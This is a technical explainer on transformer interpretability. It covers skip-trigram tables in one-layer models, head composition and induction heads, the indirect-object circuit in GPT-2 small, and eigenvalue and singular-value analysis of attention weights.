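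Small entries can also be misleading. A head may have a weight near zero for a useful pattern because another head already implements it, just as a regression can split an effect arbitrarily among correlated variables. Someone examining one head at a time would then miss that the two are interchangeable.

### What the models of 2021 learned

The one-layer models mostly had 12 heads of width 64, like a single layer of GPT-2 small. Most of their heads used much of their capacity for copying, meaning that attention to a token raised that token's logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. The QK circuit restricted copying to places where the token could plausibly come next. A test based on eigenvalues classified 10 of the 12 heads in one model as copying heads. A few heads attended mainly by position, such as to the previous token.

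Some of the copying depends on syntax. If "lambda" has appeared earlier and the text now has a dollar sign and a backslash, one head makes "lambda" more likely to come next, which would complete the LaTeX command for the Greek letter. Another head helps complete the HTML code `&nbsp;` by making "nbsp" more likely after an ampersand if "nbsp" has appeared earlier.

Other patterns make up for quirks of the tokenizer. " Ralph" with a leading space is one token, but "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark splits into "R" and "alph". In some models, a head attends from "R" back to " Ralph" and makes "alph" more likely. Elhage and colleagues observed heads that seemed to specialize partly in such cases. The tokenizer also merges runs of spaces, so one token can encode how far a line of code is indented, and heads use this to predict what comes next.

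Some skip-trigrams look senseless to readers who don't know the subject. One head makes "nes" more likely after "K" if "Israel" has appeared earlier, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing such fragments into a search engine and reading the autocompletions.

The researchers picked source tokens that gave interesting results, so the examples don't represent everything the heads do. But for each source token they showed the highest entries and marked any omissions, and they also published longer, unselected lists. The evidence is more direct than it would be in a deep model, because no later layer can change what a head has added, and the final normalization only scales it by a common factor.

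### Errors that follow from the factorization

A head's effect on a skip-trigram is the product of an attention weight and an OV entry. Elhage and colleagues compare this to writing a function of three variables as f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b) f_2(a,c), where a is the earlier token, b is the present token and c is the next token. Neither factor contains both b and c, so the head can't give a particular combination of them its own effect.

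Take a head that should support both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose that it attends to "keep" with a weight of 0.8 from "in" and 0.6 from "at", and that its OV entries for "keep" are 5 for "mind" and 4 for "bay". It makes these changes to the logits:

| Present token | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 |
| "at" | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 |

The head raises the correct phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but it also raises "keep … in bay" by 3.2 and "keep … at mind" by 3.0. Relative to a token that the head doesn't affect, "bay" becomes about 25 times as probable after "in", and "mind" becomes about 20 times as probable after "at".

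No other choice of numbers removes the problem. One row of the table is always a multiple of the other, so the table has rank 1. But a table with positive numbers for the two idioms and zeros elsewhere has rank 2. Attention weights also can't be negative, so the present token can weaken the effect of "keep" but can't reverse it.

The other paths can partly correct these errors. The direct path could lower "bay" after "in" by 3.2, but it would do so in every text, including one about boats in bay 4. Two heads could instead handle the two phrases separately, with one attending from "in" and promoting "mind" and the other attending from "at" and promoting "bay". The number of heads limits this approach. For a given source token, each head contributes a table of rank 1, so twelve heads together have a rank of at most 12, while the table has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary.

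Elhage and colleagues frequently saw such "bugs" in their models. They think the model probably still benefits overall, since one head can serve many phrases at once. They didn't measure how much the errors add to the loss, and they leave open whether larger models make them too. A deeper model can avoid them in principle, because an MLP layer can detect that "keep" and "in" occur together before the logits are computed. The factorization of the weights explains why "keep it at mind" is a likely mistake, though it looks random from outside the model.

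### Does a readable table count as understanding?

With 12 heads, a one-layer model expands into 24 tables plus one for the direct path. Together they hold about 63 billion entries, which would take a person about 2,000 years to read at one per second without a break.

Elhage and colleagues consider whether anyone can "fully understand" such a model. They compare understanding it to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. One can look up any entry and see how it affects a prediction, and no unknown algorithm remains, but nobody can keep the whole model in mind. They also call the model a compressed Chinese room and say that expanding the weights leaves "a giant pile of cards". The name comes from John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules.

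A researcher can trace exactly why the model predicted "nes" after "K", but ruling out some kind of behaviour requires searching the whole table and knowing what to search for. Checking only the largest entries isn't enough, because a large entry may involve tokens that never occur together, and many small entries can have a large combined effect.

Discarding the small entries doesn't easily solve the problem either, because many of the virtual weights in Turner, Wu and Batson's one-layer model were helpful. A shorter description therefore needs units larger than single tokens. For example, one row for "a Canadian city" could replace a separate row for each city.

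### From tokens to features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried this on GPT-2 small in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They described each head's input using 24,576 residual stream features from a public sparse autoencoder. They then trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features on each head's output, taken before multiplication by W_O. They wanted to explain when an output feature becomes active without relying on someone's impression of the texts that activate it most.

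Two scores replace the entries of the token tables:

```
value-score(k)   = d_k^T W_V^T u
attn-score(q,k)  = d_q^T W_Q^T W_K d_k
```

Here u is the encoder vector of the output feature, and d_q and d_k are the decoder vectors of two input features, q at the current token and k at an earlier one. Replacing d_q and d_k with columns of W_E turns the attention score into an entry of the expanded QK circuit. When both scores are positive, they give a rule of the form "k … q activates u". For example, a rule can connect any Canadian city and a later "speaks" to a feature that promotes "English".

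There are about 600 million possible pairs of q and k. Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 earlier features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 present-token features with the highest attention scores. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by the product of the scores or by a gradient, which estimates how much the output feature depends on each pair in real text. The gradient method found more of the active cases with fewer rules but also produced more false alarms.

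Around 100 rules described a majority of the sampled features well. A single rule, "If … then", was almost enough to describe one feature in the first layer. The rules did worse in higher layers, perhaps because the autoencoder's features are poorer units there. The test was also fairly lenient. It compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that didn't activate it, so it included few near misses that could have shown a rule was too broad.

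Skip-trigram rules also leave out that, under softmax, more attention to one token means less for the others. One feature becomes active at "com" if "://" came earlier, so it appears to detect web addresses. "twitter" has a higher attention score from "com" than "://" does (0.097 against 0.079), but its value score is −0.007, against 0.119 for "://". An earlier "twitter" therefore draws attention away from "://" and contributes almost nothing itself, so the feature stays inactive for Twitter addresses.

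Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, and it is easy to overlook if you only look at activating examples. Even in the first layer, such rules affect over a quarter of features according to the paper's abstract and over a third according to its introduction. As a check, the researchers inserted one to four copies of a distracting token before texts that matched a rule. The feature's average activation fell further with each copy.

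They also found a few features that depend on counts, including one in the first layer that was more active when "games" had occurred several times. Both kinds of rule are consistent with the algebra of the one-layer model, in which the attention weights already depend on every token in the context. But these rules show that a list of skip-trigrams is incomplete unless it also covers the competition between source tokens. The method has a similar gap because it scores feature pairs one at a time, while an attention score sums over all the pairs active at two positions.

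### N-gram statistics in trained transformers

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the last token from the others. The zero-layer model is a bigram model by construction. Larger transformers are not limited to this, but during training they also pass through a stage in which they predict much like a bigram model.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* offers a theory of how this starts. The 2026 paper approximates a transformer's weights early in training by a few statistics of the text. One is the bigram table. Another measures how interchangeable two tokens i and j are, by comparing what comes before them. Apart from some centering terms, it is

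```
P(i) P(j) Σ_k P(k comes before | i) P(k comes before | j)
```

This is large for common tokens that tend to follow the same words. A third statistic counts how often one token appears anywhere before another. It weights each of the k tokens so far by 1/k, as a head that attends to all of them equally would. The OV circuit of such a head could therefore learn broad associations, such as between a country and its capital, before the head has learned where to attend.

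The later course of training follows a regular pattern. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' predictions first resembled word frequencies, then bigram probabilities, then the probabilities of longer n-grams, up to 5-grams. A regression on word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities at the point in training where it fit best, and at least half at every point after the first steps.

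Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that don't use standard attention, went through the same phases, so the cause is probably the task of predicting the next word. As with the zero-layer model, the reason may be that short n-grams are an easy way to reduce the loss. The larger models later moved further from simple frequencies, and Michaelov and colleagues observe that they began to do well on standard benchmarks in this last phase.

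How far can such statistics describe a finished model? Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a model with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. His rules look at the last few tokens and keep each one, drop it or replace it with a wildcard that matches anything. Dropping and wildcards allow gaps, as in a skip-trigram. For each prediction, he chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's, and checked whether both had the same top token:

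| Rules available | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule: longest recent sequence found in training | 48.7% | 56.7% |
| Recent sequences of any length | 52.2% | 65.6% |
| Tokens kept or dropped | 53.1% | 71.1% |
| Tokens kept, dropped or replaced by wildcards | 54.3% | 78.0% |

The best figure was 79% with another measure of closeness, and 68% in a similar experiment on Wikipedia. The figures improve down the table partly because there are more rules to choose from once the model's answer is known. Only the fixed rule in the first row predicts the model's choice in advance. Nguyen calls his results descriptions rather than explanations because they don't show how the model selects a rule. The fit was best where models from five training runs agreed with one another, even for rare contexts.

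Svete and Cotterell proved that transformers can represent n-gram models, but this doesn't show that trained transformers learn them. *State space models can express n-gram languages* (2023) notes that the attention heads in their construction use only positions. Trained transformers mostly attend by content and learn rules that allow gaps between words.

A single attention-only layer can't represent all trigram models. With a head that always attends to the previous token a, the logit of c after b is the sum of two terms, one that depends on b and c and one that depends on a and c. No term depends on all three tokens, so the sum has much the same weakness as the product in the "keep" example.

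All these statistics come from the training text, and the weights can store them. A model can also estimate n-gram statistics from a prompt it has never seen. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) trained attention-only transformers to do this for trigrams. Models with three heads in each layer first used single-token frequencies, then bigrams, and finally trigrams. Their loss showed long plateaus and dropped suddenly when they moved from one strategy to the next. Models with a single head never progressed beyond bigrams.

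## How attention heads build on one another

In a model with two attention layers, the second layer's heads read a residual stream that contains the first layer's outputs, so they can use information that earlier heads have moved from other positions. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. A later head can use an earlier head's output to compute its values (V-composition), queries (Q-composition) or keys (K-composition).

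### The logits of a two-layer model

The second layer adds one more factor to the product for the one-layer model. With h1 and h2 for heads in the first and second layer, the logits are

```
T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h2 A^h2 ⊗ W_OV^h2) · (Id + Σ_h1 A^h1 ⊗ W_OV^h1) · (Id ⊗ W_E)
```

and multiplying out gives

```
T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E                                              direct path
  + Σ_h A^h ⊗ ( W_U W_OV^h W_E )                              single heads of both layers
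  + Σ_h2 Σ_h1 (A^h2 A^h1) ⊗ ( W_U W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E )       pairs of heads
```

A two-layer attention-only model with 12 heads per layer has 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 paths. This is 13², because a path can go through any one of a layer's 12 heads or bypass the layer. A model with 12 such layers has 13^12 paths, about 23 trillion, and more than three quarters of them run through 11 or 12 heads.

The last line of the expansion contains the V-composition. Each pair of heads acts like a single head whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of the two OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. If h1 and h2 both attend to the previous token, with weights of 0.8 and 0.9, the virtual head attends to the token two back with a weight of 0.72. The researchers often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two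 back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already attend to that position.

There are also far more virtual heads than ordinary ones. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. An ordinary head has 64 dimensions for moving information, which is a lot for a small task such as passing on whether a text is in the first or third person. Elhage and colleagues speculate that large models use virtual heads for many such small tasks.

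### Attention scores that depend on earlier heads

The expansion above treats the pattern A^h2 as given, but that pattern also depends on the first layer. Let x_i be the embedding at position i and o_i^h the output of first-layer head h there. Before the division by 8, a second-layer head's score for attending from i to j is

```
( x_i + Σ_h o_i^h )^T W_QK ( x_j + Σ_h o_j^h )

    =  x_i^T W_QK x_j                        embeddings only
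    +  Σ_h (o_i^h)^T W_QK x_j                Q-composition
    +  Σ_h x_i^T W_QK o_j^h                  K-composition
    +  Σ_h Σ_g (o_i^h)^T W_QK o_j^g          both
```

This is another 169 terms, for each second-layer head. A K-composition term becomes clearer if we write out the earlier head's output in terms of tokens:

```
Σ_k A^h[j,k] · t_i^T ( W_E^T W_QK W_OV^h W_E ) t_k
```

The earlier head moves information from another position k to position j, so the score for j now depends on the token at k, unlike in a one-layer model.

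Two heads combined through V-composition behave like a single head, because together they still move information from one position to another. Q- and K-composition can't be reduced to a single head this way because their terms pass through the later head's softmax.

### An induction head, step by step

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the present token and copies the token that followed it. In small two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found that composition served mainly to build such heads. Take the sequence A B C A, with a special start token in front:

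| Token | START | A | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token copied here by the first-layer head | START | START | A | B | C |
| Score from the last position | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies information about it, so the stream at B includes the information that A came before. The induction head, in the second layer, forms its query at the last position from the current token, A. Its keys come from what the first-layer head wrote, so the query matches the key at B. With the illustrative scores in the table, which are already divided by 8, B receives an attention weight of 0.99. The induction head's OV circuit then raises the logit of the token it attends to. If the circuit's entry for B is 5, B's logit rises by about 4.95.

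The matrix W_E^T W_QK W_OV W_E, with W_OV from the previous-token head, must have its large entries where the two tokens are the same. The matrix W_U W_OV W_E, with W_OV from the induction head, must raise each token's own logit. B's attention score must also be much higher than the others. Among 500 tokens, a score of 6 would give B a weight of only 0.45 if every other score were 0, and a weight of 0.99 would need a score of about 10.8.

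Unlike the one-layer copying heads, an induction head doesn't rely on statistics about which tokens usually follow each other, so it should work even on meaningless text. Elhage and colleagues tested this by drawing random tokens from the vocabulary and repeating the sequence three times. When a token repeated, the induction heads attended to the token that had followed its earlier copy. If a token has no earlier copy, these heads attend to the start token and do almost nothing.

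Attention patterns alone reveal what the induction head does but not the role of the previous-token head. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) isolated that role in a two-layer model trained on a task that requires learning from context. The researchers removed the first-layer heads' outputs from the final sum but kept the second layer's attention patterns and values unchanged. Accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so by the end of training the first layer contributed almost entirely through the second, although it had also helped directly earlier in training.

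Other induction heads match more than one preceding token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-2 also seems to have some induction heads that work by position arithmetic with Q-composition.

### Why one layer is not enough

In a single layer, the key at B can't contain the fact that A came before it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a formal version of this limitation in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. For a one-layer transformer with h heads, vectors of width m and p-bit numbers to solve the task on every sequence of n tokens, h·m·p must grow at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer needs only a constant number of heads, a constant width and a number of bits that grows with log n.

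The proof uses a two-player game. Alice has k bits, and Bob wants one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If only Alice can send a message, it must contain at least k bits. The two players then write a sequence together in which each of Alice's bits follows a symbol of Bob's. Bob writes "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before the others, and the sequence ends with another "?". A model that solves the induction task must output the bit Bob wants at the end.

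In one layer, each token's key and value depend only on that token and its position. Alice can therefore compute her tokens' share of each head's softmax by herself. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted average of her values and the logarithm of their total weight, and he can then work out the model's answer. The message has h·m·p bits, up to a constant factor. If it had fewer than k bits, the players would have solved the problem with less communication than the minimum, so no such model can exist.

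This bound concerns growth with n and doesn't rule out a one-layer model of ordinary size. For one layer of GPT-2 small with 16-bit numbers, h·m·p is 147,456, while the model's context holds only 1,024 tokens. The evidence that real one-layer models lack induction heads comes from Olsson and colleagues, who trained such models and found that the heads never formed.

They then changed the architecture to test the explanation. In the modified models, each head could mix the key of the previous token into the present one:

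```
k_j  →  s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1}          s between 0 and 1, learned separately for each head
```

This gives the key the information that K-composition would otherwise have to supply. With the change, one-layer models could learn from context, which they couldn't do before, and deeper models developed this ability earlier in training.

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two attention layers with one head each, and no MLP layers, are enough to implement an induction head. In its construction, the first head can attend by relative position alone and the second by content alone. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends this two-layer result to induction heads that match the last k tokens, for any k.

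Training may be slow to find a solution even when one exists. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters, and found that three of those dimensions account for the appearance of the induction head. The time until it appears grows with the square of the context length.

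### Measuring composition

Virtual weights allow a researcher to look for composition without running the model. Let W be the OV matrix of an earlier head and R the matrix with which a later head reads. The composition score of Elhage and colleagues is

```
C = ‖R W‖ / ( ‖R‖ ‖W‖ )

R = W_QK^T for Q-composition,   W_QK for K-composition,   W_OV for V-composition
```

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 if the later head reads nothing that the earlier one writes.

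Even unrelated matrices score above 0. Elhage and colleagues estimated this baseline from random matrices of the same shapes and subtracted it. Wang (2026) derived it exactly in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. If one matrix is rotated at random relative to the other, C² averages 1/d, where d is the width of the stream. In GPT-2 small, the chance score is therefore about 0.036.

The four-dimensional stream in which component A wrote to B but not to C shows why the baseline matters. For A and B, ‖R W‖, ‖R‖ and ‖W‖ are all 2, so the score is 0.5. That is exactly chance level in a stream of width 4, even though B receives information from A. For A and C, the score is 0, far below chance.

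The original composition diagram of 2021 showed one striking result for a two-layer model. The only strong composition was K-composition, between a single first-layer head and the induction heads. Chris Olah, one of the researchers, later reported that the diagram contained an error. To save time, their software had rearranged the products of matrices. This is valid for eigenvalues and for the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), which are the same for AB and BA apart from extra zero eigenvalues. It isn't valid for the Frobenius norm:

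```
A = 1 0      B = 0 1      AB = 0 1  (norm 1)      BA = 0 0  (norm 0)
    0 0          0 0           0 0                     0 0
```

For K-composition, the software measured W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T instead of W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V. The result was large only if the induction head built its queries from the subspace into which the earlier head had moved information. A previous-token head and an induction head should meet this condition, so the faulty measure showed their composition but missed most other composition.

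The corrected diagram still shows the K-composition with the previous-token head, but it also shows more composition elsewhere, mainly between two of the induction heads and a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. So the model was less simple than it had seemed. The error affected no other diagram.

The square of the norm is a trace, so it can be computed quickly without this mistake. Wang used this to score every pair of components in GPT-2 small, neurons included, from the weights alone in 15 seconds. Among heads, 47% of the scores were well above chance, too many for each to be informative. He therefore selected scores that stood out among pairs of the same kind at the same distance in layers, which left 1,051 of 28,512. For all five induction heads in the model, the earlier head with the highest K-composition score was the same previous-token head, head 11 in layer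 4.

A high score still doesn't show that a model uses the connection. *Talking Heads* (2024) compared the scores with measured effects between heads in GPT-2 small and got a usable measure by first splitting the matrices into simpler components.

### How much do virtual heads contribute?

No single virtual head stood out in the two-layer model, but 144 small contributions could still add up. Elhage and colleagues checked this by removing all paths above a certain length. These paths exist only in the expanded formula, so there is no stored value to set to zero. The researchers instead ran the model several times on the same text:

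```
Run 1    Save all attention patterns.
Run 2    Use the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream.
Run 3    Use the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add the one saved in run 2.
Run 4    Use the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add the one saved in run 3.
```

In run 2, only the direct path reaches the logits. The heads receive only embeddings, so the outputs they save are the single-head terms. Run 3 adds these terms to the stream, and run 4 adds the virtual heads, which restores the full two-layer model. The drop in loss from one run to the next measures what the additional paths contribute. Deeper models need more runs, but the number grows with depth, not with the number of paths.

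The virtual heads reduced the loss very little. Most of the reduction came from the direct path and the single heads, especially those in the second layer. This result understates the importance of composition, because the saved attention patterns already include the effects of Q- and K-composition. Induction heads count here as single heads, although where they attend depends on the first layer.

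Larger models might rely more on virtual heads, as Elhage and colleagues suspected. Wang's scores give some evidence about this. The table shows the share of head pairs that lie at least two standard deviations above or below chance:

| Model | Q-composition | K-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 61% / 27% | 55% / 34% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 large | 70% / 15% | 63% / 23% | 32% / 51% |
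| Pythia-2.8B | 52% / 12% | 55% / 14% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50% / 10% | 84% / 4% | 31% / 50% |

In all seven models that Wang examined, V-composition was more often below chance than above it. This pattern came from training, since randomly initialized models were at chance, but Wang leaves the reason open. In Pythia, the pattern appeared only after the first thousand steps, later than the strong connections did.

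This fits the result for the two-layer model, but how much virtual heads matter in larger models remains unclear. A quarter of the pairs in GPT-2 small is about 2,400 virtual heads, and the scores don't measure their effect on the loss. V-composition can also help determine where a later head attends. The path-order method would then attribute the benefit to the later head, because it keeps the attention patterns fixed.

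### Induction heads in larger models

An induction head's weights are hard to interpret in a large model with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined these heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token and must raise the logits of the tokens it attends to.

With this definition, they studied how induction heads relate to in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it receives more context. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Across 34 models, in-context learning rose abruptly early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Induction heads formed in the same period, but the one-layer models showed neither change.

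The changes in individual predictions seem to come from induction heads. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became much better at completing "Dursleys" after its first appearances. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice before.

Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from their small models. In those without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. The researchers did not run this test on their largest models, where the evidence is mostly that induction heads and in-context learning appear together. Other kinds of composition might develop in the same period and cause part of the improvement.

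Some induction heads do more than copy literally. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one also attended to the corresponding next word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another attended mostly to earlier lines of the same category in a made-up classification task. These cases suggest how a copying mechanism could support more general learning, but we can't tell from a few chosen heads how much of that learning such heads account for.

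*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the ablations to larger models by setting the outputs of all induction heads to zero. On synthetic token sequences, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion became much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The sequences were designed to be learnable from context alone, so the result may not apply to ordinary text.

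Induction heads are also only part of the mechanism for handling repeated tokens. Wang grouped the heads of GPT-2 small by the strength of their connections, and one group of 30 contained all five induction heads. Replacing the group's outputs with their averages removed 94.7% of the model's advantage on a repeated random sequence. Replacing only the five induction heads' outputs removed 60.8%, and random groups with the same number of heads in each layer had a median effect of 1.9%.

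### Identifying an indirect object

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues investigated how GPT-2 small does this task, which they call indirect object identification. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of cases, with an average difference of 3.56.

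They described a circuit of 26 heads that uses all three kinds of composition. For the example sentence, it works as follows:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and write that the name is a duplicate. Induction heads produce the same signal through K-composition with previous-token heads, so here they help to detect a repetition instead of continuing it.
2. At the final "to", "S-inhibition" heads attend to the second "John" and bring the signal to the end of the sentence. Their values come from what the earlier heads wrote, which is V-composition.
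3. "Name mover" heads at the same position read this signal in their queries. This Q-composition steers their attention away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy it.

The researchers traced the connections backwards from the logits with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced a head's output along one chosen path with its output from a sentence with three unrelated names. If the difference between the two names' logits fell, the path had carried useful information. They identified four S-inhibition heads by patching the paths into the name movers' queries.

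"Interpretability in the Wild" separately tested whether name mover heads copy names. It took each name's vector after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by each name mover's OV matrix, then by the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The account is incomplete. The circuit failed the hardest tests of whether it contained every relevant head, and backup heads took over when the researchers removed the name movers. The study also left the MLP layers intact. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

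A model trained only for this task needs a much smaller circuit. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced the sentences to six tokens, with six possible names and the repeated name always in the same position. A one-layer model with one head couldn't choose between the two names in a sentence, but a model with two heads reached perfect accuracy. One head wrote roughly the sum of the two names and the other wrote roughly the correct name minus the incorrect one, so adding their outputs cancelled the incorrect name.

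Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complex than a task requires because the models learn many tasks at once. Another possible explanation is the fixed format, which lets a head find the repeated name by its position and subtract it without first detecting the repetition. In ordinary sentences, the position varies. The model also saw all 60 possible sequences in every training step, so its perfect score isn't evidence that it generalizes.

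Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, then removed the first head's output from the second head's query, key and value inputs, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% without Q-composition, 93% without V-composition and 27% without K-composition. The paper's abstract attributes the composition mainly to queries and keys, but these figures suggest it depends mainly on queries and values.

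## Eigenvalues and singular values of the weight matrices

A head's expanded OV circuit is too large to inspect directly, but its rank is at most 64, so a few dozen directions and strengths describe it completely. Researchers mostly extract these with an eigendecomposition or a singular value decomposition. Eigenvalues describe how a matrix scales the directions it maps onto themselves, which makes them useful for detecting copying. The singular value decomposition separates the directions a matrix reads from those it writes, and can also be used to find which parts of the residual stream two heads share.

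### Eigenvalues and copying

An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. For the OV circuit M = W_U W_OV W_E, v is a weighted combination of tokens. If λ is positive, full attention to this combination raises the logits of the same combination. The entries of v usually have both signs, so v contrasts two groups of tokens, such as singular and plural words. Tokens in each group then raise the logits of their own group and lower those of the other.

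Since AB and BA share their nonzero eigenvalues (if ABv = λv, then BA(Bv) = λ(Bv)), the circuit can shrink to a small matrix:

```
(W_U W_O)(W_V W_E)      50,257 × 50,257
(W_V W_E)(W_U W_O)      64 × 64
```

A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many are complex. Elhage and colleagues take this from the theory of Ginibre matrices, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. An OV circuit is a product of several matrices, so the theory doesn't strictly apply, but they found a similar distribution in their models before training. Dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values gives a single score, which is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and about 0 for a random matrix.

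This test classifies 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as copying heads, and the largest entries of their OV circuits are consistent with that result. Elhage and colleagues also considered other measures, such as the diagonal of the matrix, which holds each token's effect on its own logit, and how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. These measures broadly agreed, but none fully defines copying. In slightly larger models, some heads copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verbs without repeating any particular token.

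Positive eigenvalues don't prove that every token promotes itself. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, with this OV circuit:

```
                 attend to a    attend to b
logit of a            4              3
logit of b           −2             −1
```

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, with eigenvectors (1, −1) and (3, −2), so the score is the maximum of 1. Yet attention to b lowers b's logit by 1 and raises a's by 3. This can happen because the eigenvectors are only about 11 degrees apart. If they were orthogonal, positive eigenvalues would make every diagonal entry positive. In general, the eigenvalues determine only the sum of the diagonal entries, here 4 − 1 = 1 + 2, so a positive sum means copying on average.

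Elhage and colleagues used the same statistic to check their account of induction heads, which predicts that both an induction head's OV circuit and the matrix that matches tokens through the previous-token head should have positive eigenvalues. They plotted every head by both scores, and all the induction heads scored high on both. This result adds evidence beyond the strong K-composition that first drew their attention to these heads, because strong composition only makes the matching matrix large, and a large matrix can have eigenvalues of either sign.

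### Singular vectors as read and write directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

```
M = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_k^T
```

Each part takes the dot product of the input with a read direction v_k, multiplies it by a strength σ_k and adds the result along a write direction u_k. The strengths, called singular values, are never negative. The read directions are orthogonal to one another, and so are the write directions. The two-token matrix above has singular values of about 5.46 and 0.37. Its main part has the read direction (0.82, 0.58), roughly "either token", and the write direction (0.91, −0.40), or "more a, less b". This describes the matrix better than its eigenvalues do.

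For a head in GPT-2 small, W_OV has at most 64 such parts. In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the AI company Conjecture tried to interpret them in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They decomposed the OV and MLP matrices, projected the singular vectors into the vocabulary with the unembedding and listed the highest-scoring tokens. Many lists had a clear theme. One head in layer 22 had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Flipping the signs of both u_k and v_k leaves their product unchanged, so they also looked at the lowest-scoring tokens for each direction. One direction had words for fire at one end and ice at the other.

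Millidge and Black then labelled 40 directions in each of the 24 MLP input matrices by hand. They accepted a direction if about 70 to 80% of its top tokens shared a meaning. Most directions passed in the later layers, but few did in the earliest ones. Labelling this many directions guards against cherry-picking, which is a concern with the attention heads they displayed. But they judged the lists themselves, and it is easy to count loosely related tokens as sharing a meaning. They also had GPT-3 label directions, and its labels didn't show the decline in interpretability among weaker singular vectors that they had found by hand.

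Millidge and Black's baseline was a matrix of random numbers, which gave no meaningful lists of tokens, so the unembedding doesn't turn every direction into a theme. A stricter test would check whether the singular vectors are easier to interpret than random directions in the subspace that a trained matrix writes to. SVD was already known to find interpretable topics in a simple table of which words occur in which documents, so a readable direction may reflect word associations rather than a step in the model's computation. Deleting a singular vector changed the logits of related tokens more than those of other tokens, but Millidge and Black found it surprisingly hard to change the model's final output this way.

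*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the singular values of weight matrices with those of a purely random matrix, which follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Deviations from this law suggest learning. In BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B, some types of matrices deviated strongly and others stayed close to their initialization. The deviations appeared among the smallest singular values as well as the largest, and in both cases the corresponding singular vectors overlapped with the directions along which the model's activations vary. Keeping only the largest singular values can therefore discard something the model has learned.

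### Subspaces for communication between heads

In known circuits in GPT-2 small, pairs of whole heads often have composition scores no higher than those of random pairs. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick split the earlier head's OV matrix into its 64 parts and scored each part separately. They tested this on the circuit for indirect object identification, in which S-inhibition heads steer a name mover's attention away from the repeated name.

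Head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from 0) is an S-inhibition head. One of its parts had a composition score with name mover 9.9 five standard deviations above the average of its parts. The other inhibition heads also had one or two dominant parts, and duplicate-token head 3.0 connected to the inhibition heads through two. The method found no such outlier between a previous-token head and an induction head, so it identified narrow channels for Q- and V-composition but not for this case of K-composition.

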